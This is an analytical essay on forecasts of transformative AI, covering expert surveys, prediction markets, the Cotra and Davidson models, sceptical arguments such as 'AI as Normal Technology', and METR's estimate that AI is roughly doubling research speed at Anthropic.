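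LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour. HLMI is harder to achieve because it must also do physical work and cost less than human workers. Yet LEAP's experts, surveyed in 2026, gave a slightly later year for AGI than AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for HLMI. One reason may be that LEAP asked when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may not happen until years after a system meets the definition.

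LEAP also asked about AI's effect on society, which is closer to the definition of transformative AI. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24 percent chance of being at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11 percent chance of being at Level 10. If Level 9 is the threshold for transformative AI, experts gave it a 35 percent chance of arriving within 14 years, and superforecasters gave it about 32 percent.

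So the experts appear to think a transformation by 2040 is more likely than AGI by 2039. This may be reasonable, since AI could transform the world while still failing at some occupations. The figures are also different statistics. The 35 percent is an average, which a few confident people can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. Still, the gap suggests that forecasts of AGI are a poor substitute for forecasts of transformation.

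### Prediction markets

Prediction markets and forecasting sites give earlier dates. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates for AGI on prediction markets were in the 2030s. On Metaculus, where people forecast without betting money, estimates for "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five years after 2025, even for questions that require skill at robotics.

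Forecasts on these sites differ from the surveys partly because the questions differ. A forecasting site needs a question that someone can settle, so it often defines AGI by a list of tests, and AI may pass them all long before it can do every job. The people who choose to forecast AI on these sites are also likely to be unusually interested in it. But they can change their forecasts the day after a new model comes out, whereas AI Impacts took more than a year to publish its latest survey.

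Markets are less useful for estimating the chance by 2100. Someone who buys a contract on AGI by 2100 might have to wait 74 years to be paid, so the price would reflect interest rates and traders' life expectancy as well as their beliefs about AGI.

### Two calculations of the odds

Two reports for Open Philanthropy tried to calculate a probability instead of asking people for one. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI using 2020 methods. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra used biology to get a range. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 operations. Evolution might have taken around 10^41, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in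 between, based on training a neural network about the size of the brain.

Cotra then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly chips would get cheaper and how much companies would be willing to spend. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the weighted range that a company could afford by then. It came to about 50 percent by the early 2050s and about 80 percent by 2100. About half of the remaining 20 percent came from the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.

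Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, which now looks much too slow. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, a halving time of two and a half years cuts the requirement about fivefold, while a halving time of eight months cuts it about 500-fold. Cotra had already moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, in 2022.

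Faster progress has less effect on the probability by 2100. Under the original assumptions, companies could already afford most of the range by then, and cheaper training doesn't help if no amount of computation on the list is enough. Evidence has also emerged against the lowest anchor, a lifetime's worth of computation. By 2022, companies had trained models with more than 10^24 operations, and none of them transformed the world. Cotra had given this anchor only about 5 percent of the weight, so the evidence didn't weaken the case for the model much.

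Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) deliberately uses far less information. Imagine someone who knows only that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded. Davidson treats each year as a trial. Other ambitious research goals suggest roughly a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, and each failure makes the goal look a little harder. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

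1 / (300 + *n*).

After 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 370. The chance that all of the next 74 years fail is (299 + 70) / (299 + 144), or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of AGI by 2100. Davidson also tried replacing years as the trials with research effort and computing power, both of which have grown quickly. His central estimate across all versions was about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

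The formula counts the years since 2021 only as about five more failures, which lower the probability slightly. Versions that count trials by computing power have also had many more trials than someone who expected slower growth would have predicted. But the most important evidence since 2021 is how much AI can now do, which the method deliberately excludes. So 20 percent is a reasonable starting point before considering what language models can do, but a poor final estimate.

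| Forecast | Milestone | Made in | Even odds by | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | Just under 80% |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | October 2023 | 2116 | Just under 50% |
| Adamczewski's pooled version | Both of the above | October 2023 answers | 2073 | Just under 80% |
| LEAP experts | AGI, as judged by the panel | April–May 2026 | About 2057 | 80% |
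| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020 | Early 2050s | About 80% |
| Davidson | AGI | 2021 | After 2100 | About 20% |

The four figures near 80 percent do not independently confirm the same claim. Two come from the same survey, and the figures refer to different milestones. Experts on the panel have probably read both the survey and Cotra.

### How reliable the forecasts are

None of the long-range forecasts has reached its target date, so nobody can check whether events that these experts call 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time. AI Impacts itself calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It reasonably points out that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that a guess by thousands of informed people is often better than an unstated one.

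Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and the experts have mostly expected slower progress than what happened. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, about three years after the survey, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had proved the hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Alpöge guided the early work, so a strict judge might not count this as AI solving the problem unaided, but the forecast was still off by a very wide margin.

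LEAP has a similar record over months instead of decades. In spring 2026 its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that could already do this for tasks of 3.1 hours. In late 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had also found that benchmark results were exceeding most panellists' near-term expectations. Bolder forecasters have sometimes done better. Forecasters in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) expected AI to close most of the gap with the best humans on a test of research engineering that year, and by May it had passed the median human expert.

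The misses are a reason to expect earlier dates, but they don't show how much earlier. The mathematics forecast was 24 years too late, but this is not a sound basis for subtracting 24 years from every date. Mathematics is a good subject for AI because proofs are unusually easy to check. HLMI and full automation depend on the last tasks AI learns to do, and those may include physical work for which there is little training data.

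Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The gap between Anthropic's staff and the US public is wider. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91 percent of the company's staff and 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

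Anthropic's staff know more than the public about what the newest models can do. But they also chose to work at an AI company, many own a stake in its success, and their jobs are easier than most for AI to do. Their forecasts about software deserve more weight than their forecasts about nursing. AI Impacts avoids some of this problem by inviting everyone who has published in relevant venues, though 85 percent of them didn't take part. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

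The age of the answers is a bigger problem. AI Impacts collected its 2023 answers three years ago and its newest ones in December 2024, before nearly all the progress that persuaded the AI Futures Project to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Even LEAP's answers predate METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. Forecasters who have revised their views since then have tended to make large changes. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

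If everyone expects the next survey to give earlier dates than the last one, the last one is already out of date, and it makes sense to adjust for this before the next one is published. A median HLMI date in the 2030s seems easier to defend today than 2047. A deliberate slowdown could still delay HLMI until the later dates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

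The chance by 2100 is less sensitive to all this than the medians are. If LEAP's experts moved their conditional date from 2050 to 2035, they could still keep their 80 percent, because both years are well before 2100. The other 20 percent has to cover a catastrophe, a very long slowdown, a panel that never agrees, and the possibility that AI stops short of doing everything people can do. Fast progress on benchmarks is some evidence against that last possibility but can't rule it out. The researchers who put the chance of full automation near zero even by 2100 presumably had something like it in mind.

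## The view that no such transformation should be expected

The best-known sceptical arguments are more modest than the near-zero answers in the survey. Some sceptics think that societies take up new technology too slowly for a sudden transformation. Others think that self-improvement runs into limits, or point out that no AI has yet kept improving itself without human help. Others distrust forecasts of human-level AI because so many earlier ones failed. These arguments challenge different assumptions, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

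### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the most influential of these arguments, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In his July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. But he and Kapoor deny that the transformation will be quick, or that anything an AI company achieves in a laboratory will set it off.

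They argue that a capability has little effect by itself. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations then have to reorganise around it. In software, the models have improved, companies have built coding agents, and programmers have learned to work with them. Reorganising might mean that each firm writes its own software instead of buying it. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

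Part of his evidence concerns reliability. An AI agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks might succeed on the same 70 percent every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, in which case someone has to check all of its work. Benchmarks usually give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability separately, and found that they improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

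He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI makes that third 100 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + 1/300) ≈ 1.5.

This is Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan also apply to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The result depends heavily on the share that AI can speed up. If that share were 90 percent, the same calculation would give a factor of about nine.

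### What happened when factories electrified

The main historical evidence is the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts throughout the building, so owners built several floors to keep the shafts short. When electricity came, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then spread a factory over a single floor in a lighter building, place machines in the order that materials moved, and stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest.

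This took a long time. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of factory power in 1900 and about 50 percent in 1920, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition*. The productivity gains did not appear in the statistics until after 1915, and the largest came in the 1920s. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper, explains that engineers saw the potential by 1900, but scrapping steam plants that still worked made no sense. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco.

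The usual figure of two to four decades depends partly on the starting date. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s and gets nearly half a century, while counting from 1900 gives about two decades. A 2025 article in the IMF's magazine cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains also came slowly, arriving only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

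The best reply is that AI, unlike the electric motor, might do some of the reorganising itself, such as redesigning factories or retraining workers. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it can, a new firm staffed by AI could organise itself around the technology from the start, and older firms would have to compete with it.

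Narayanan answers that many of the obstacles lie outside the firm. Trials of a new medical treatment often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and regulations prohibit some uses of AI outright. He also wants people to refuse to let AI own and run companies. These are good reasons to expect delay, but some of the obstacles are rules that people can change. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats clinical trials as only the "starting point" of the analysis, then turns to how to make them faster. Bottlenecks that people are trying to remove are poor evidence for a fixed delay of forty years.

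The AI results of 2026 have little bearing on this argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an enormous advance in capability, but it did not change how hospitals or courts work. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up describes work inside one company. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The drawback is that the argument is hard to test with laboratory results. Evidence against it would have to come from the economy, such as whole industries reorganising within a few years.

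### Where Narayanan and Kapoor have moved

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect slow diffusion, but they have become more open about self-improvement. In an earlier conversation with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement (RSI), if it came, would follow the same slow pattern. In July 2026 he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave RSI as an example. He thinks companies can achieve RSI in the laboratory. But he distinguishes it from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of the four guarantees any of the others.

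On 10 November, the day the AI Futures Project published its forecast for 2027, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They wrote that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and that one of their priorities is measuring progress towards RSI. They still expect people and organisations, more than the technology, to set the pace of social change. This is far from the popular idea that they think AI is overhyped, a reading they had objected to before. When the disappointing release of GPT-5 brought them new supporters, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

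In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which a scientist finds a surprising connection between unrelated problems. Four months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. In his defence, Narayanan had also said that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, and a computer can check a proof. But knowing how to check a proof is not enough to find one, and mathematicians had failed to find this one since 1859. Anyone who took "nowhere close" literally in July should now think that AI is more creative than they did then, at least in mathematics.

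### Chollet's argument that self-improvement meets limits

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning software, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the best-known attack on I. J. Good's idea. One of his arguments is that no intelligence is truly general. A human brain is specialised for a human body and a human upbringing, and would do badly in the body of an octopus. He also cited a "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

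Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

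(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the chance of heads on the next toss under Laplace's rule is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule includes no information about which side the coin favors, but within a few hundred tosses it does nearly as well as a rule designed for that particular coin. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated, a pattern that Laplace's rule can't detect. Some methods therefore work in far more real situations than others, and an AI could be more general than a person without being good at everything conceivable. Yudkowsky's argument on this point is fairly clearly the stronger one.

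Chollet's other argument is stronger. In the interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion. No system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His example is science, which keeps producing better tools for doing science but, in his view, advances at a roughly steady pace. One bottleneck is that researchers find it harder to communicate with one another as their field grows.

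But a limit can be very high. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older essay on Chollet's side of the debate, explains that growth which eventually levels off looks like exponential growth in its first half. Rapid progress today therefore can't prove that an explosion is coming, but nobody can tell from the curve alone where it will flatten either. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch and far surpassed human players in three days. Any limit it met was well above the human level. Go is an unusually easy case, though, because the program could play as many games as needed and each game had a clear winner.

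Recent versions of the argument rely more on data. In September, Ramez Naam (2026) used a formal model of diminishing returns in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to estimate that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also cited the absence of visible acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published its estimate of a twofold acceleration, which weakens that reason considerably. The estimate doesn't refute the rest of his case, because bottlenecks are compatible with a single doubling of speed. Naam had acknowledged that he might be wrong and noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

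Some people in this camp still expect great changes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that adding more agents and chips will bring more waste and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. It borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The essay still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, so it disputes Good's intelligence explosion but not the assumption that AI will be transformative.

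### No AI has kept improving itself without people

Mohamed El Louadi writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that, sixty years after Good's paper, no system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. He adds that experiments designed to produce it gave modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that human researchers came up with every major new design. He concludes that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

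His claim about autonomy still seems true. Anthropic said the same of its own systems in June 2026, and in September Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) still described autonomous self-improvement as a prospect. A founder of Recursive, a start-up trying to build a self-improving model, says in *AI that improves itself indefinitely* that "no one has yet achieved" it.

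The sixty years are much weaker evidence than they sound. For nearly all of that time, no AI could do any useful AI research, so nobody should have expected it to improve itself. Even forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 expected no fully autonomous self-improvement in 2025. Some of El Louadi's other evidence is poor. He argues that returns are diminishing because annual gains on the MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

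Better evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six.

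The agents' failures came mostly from poor judgement. They proposed sensible ideas, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and gave them up too quickly. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. A second test on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results.

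SAR requires this sort of judgement, so the experiment is evidence against the idea that agents were close to SAR in the summer. But it is very small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the work. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

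METR's estimate is a problem for sceptics because it suggests that AI can greatly speed up AI research before it can do the research alone. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) is unconvinced. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, he points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful on the grounds that it might help competitors. Because outsiders can't check the most important step, the estimate should have wide error bars, but this doesn't justify assuming that the speed-up is zero.

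Kapoor and Narayanan expect progress on checkable tasks to make AI cheaper and faster to run, but not to produce broad self-improvement. They admit they don't yet know whether the weakness they found is an obstacle to RSI. If companies can get most of the way to RSI by improving whatever a computer can score, poor judgement about open-ended questions may not slow them much.

### The record of failed predictions

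One argument for this view is that informed people have repeatedly predicted human-level AI within a few decades and been wrong, so there is little reason to trust the people predicting it now. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's early date of 2021 have also passed.

Past failed predictions are a good reason to doubt any particular year, but they are only weak evidence against a transformation by 2100. Tom Davidson calculated that, after seventy years without success, there is still a 17 percent chance of AGI by 2100, without considering what AI can now do. People could have made the same argument against any long-awaited technology the year before it arrived.

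Narayanan likes to cite a more recent failed prediction. About a decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Radiologists have since taken up AI enthusiastically, yet their number has grown, partly because cheaper scans create more demand for scans. Translators have also kept their jobs, even though machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. These cases support the claim that capable AI can take a long time to change an occupation, but they are not evidence that AI will fail to become capable.

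The forecasting record has also become more mixed. In the past few years forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a result like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to come decades later than it did. Mowshowitz thinks past failures matter much less than what happens next. That goes a bit far, since a forecaster's record helps show how much to trust the next forecast. But sceptics have now made wrong forecasts too, so the record no longer favours them.

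### Which versions deny arrival by 2100

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out a transformation this century. Narayanan expects society to have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now". Even their comparison with electrification leaves enough time, since forty years from 2025 is 2065, and a society that began reorganising only in 2045 and took fifty years would finish in 2095. Their view counts against a transformation that is sudden or comes in the next few years. They offer it as the median outcome, without probabilities, and make no prediction about what comes after it.

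Chollet's bottleneck argument, Naam's estimate and the idea of lossy self-improvement count against an explosion, but they are compatible with RSI in the wide sense and with a transformation that arrives through decades of steady progress. El Louadi's argument is about what had happened by late 2025, so it supports doubt about the near future but has little bearing on the 2080s. The failed predictions justify wider uncertainty in both directions. Even Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's estimate of a less than 1 percent chance of transformative AGI covers only the years up to 2043.

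Denying arrival by 2100 requires a stronger premise, such as that machines will lack some essential human ability for another 74 years, or that people will keep AI out of most important work for that long. Chollet's claim that no intelligence is general comes closest to the first premise, and it is the weaker of his two arguments. Even if true, it would rule out high-level machine intelligence and full automation more clearly than transformative AI. Steam engines could do very few of the things people do, but they still helped bring about the industrial revolution.

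## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but how much is much less clear. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, and forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 rely heavily on it. The measurement showing that Anthropic's pace doubled has wide error bars. The estimate of AI's share of that doubling is closer to an informed guess, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

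### What METR did

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. It is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

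METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful facts about each model was the date most employees could start using it. A model may help with research long before its release, or without ever being released, so public launches alone give a late and incomplete picture of the company's progress.

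METR's main estimate uses scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and from evidence they could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

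METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI's share was perhaps 80 percent by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on AI's share. One researcher there said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

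### How far to trust the 1.9

The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score but leaves out some of the largest uncertainties, which come from the choice of models and the way the scale is built. Merging many benchmarks into one scale requires inferring how hard each task is, and the distance between two high scores depends partly on that inference. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate of 1.9 changed to values between 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, and 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

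The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the later rise only makes up for that. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading figure. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make its later progress look more impressive.

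A one-time jump would matter less than a lasting change of pace, but the two are hard to distinguish in the public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that reading, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But there could still have been both a jump and a faster pace. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points quite well. That was a quick exercise on a forum, but with so few points, several shapes will fit.

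Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR. METR could say where the missing evidence mattered, but not what it was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. Publishing everything might not have settled the argument, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. I see no reason to think METR slanted its conclusions, but outsiders can't check them for honest mistakes without seeing the evidence.

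The benchmarks are also limited to "well-specified tasks", meaning work that someone can state clearly and grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how well the findings apply to messier work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering for a research paper and still choose poor experiments. A company's models may therefore double their pace on gradable tasks while their research judgement improves much more slowly.

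Anthropic's own statements have moved towards METR's figure. In April 2026 the company said that AI had not come close to doubling its rate of progress. In August, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, it said research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version of that August report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

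The difference between "just below two" and "two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. The company meets it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

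### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up its researchers' work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her calculation starts from "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. Suppose that effective compute normally grows a hundredfold a year, tenfold from more chips and tenfold from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, that is one step from each. Doubling the pace means four steps a year instead of two. If chips still supply one, algorithms have to supply three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. In general, if chips normally contribute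 *c* steps a year and algorithms *a*, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

2 + *c*/*a*.

If algorithms normally contribute twice as much as chips, the answer is 2.5. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 this way, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress depends on compute as well as labour, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes the two combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each gets the power one-half, so with compute fixed, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour (2² to 3²).

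Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and more compute made up for the loss of easy ideas. Hiring hasn't sped up to match the faster research, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at the new rate. Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress, researchers may now need an uplift of about ten to maintain it, meaning each would work as if they had ten days for every day that actually passes. This is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

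| Quantity | Cotra's figure | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times as fast | METR's central estimate is right and AI caused nearly all of the change |
| Algorithmic progress | 2–3 times as fast | Training compute kept growing at its old rate, and algorithms normally contribute at least half of progress |
| Labour, at the start | 4–9 times as much | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grew no faster than before |
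| Labour, now | About 10 times as much | Ideas have become harder to find at roughly the rate Cotra guesses |

METR's finding about training compute supports part of the second row. The rest of the table is mostly assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour had a weight of one-third, researchers would need to be eight to 27 times as productive, rather than four to nine, because the calculation would use a cube instead of a square. If Anthropic had instead given its researchers 1.5 times the experiment compute that the old trend implied, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to six. The final figure of ten is a judgement that Cotra calls very uncertain.

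The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting point. METR's low figure of 1.3 means a 1.24-fold speed-up from AI if AI caused 80 percent of the increase. If algorithms and chips normally contribute equally, algorithms then improve about 1.5 times as fast, and labour needs to rise only 2.2-fold. With METR's high figure of 3, labour would need to rise almost 18-fold. So even if all of Cotra's assumptions hold, the assessment is compatible with anything from a very good assistant to something close to a new kind of workforce. Her argument shows that a true doubling would imply an enormous change in how research gets done, but it can't show that a doubling has happened.

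### What the amount of code implies

Another estimate starts from what researchers produce. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, tried to estimate the real gain.

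Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a Cobb–Douglas function, producing eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. At an eightfold increase, this estimate hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce that much while spending less time on it, whereas if it is a good substitute, they must have moved more of their time into coding.

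A bigger problem is that the new code may be worse. AI may help most with unimportant code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines with access to AI, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for the extra lines as well, using the 1.8 figure, leaves an uplift of about two. People may also write programs that nobody needs because it has become easy and fun. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding too. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

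Running Cotra's steps backwards from a labour uplift of 2.5 gives algorithms that improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up by October, which would have required labour uplift to reach nearly six within a few months. That could have happened, since Anthropic's models improved a lot over the summer and the code figures leave out other kinds of help, but the code data alone gave no reason to expect it.

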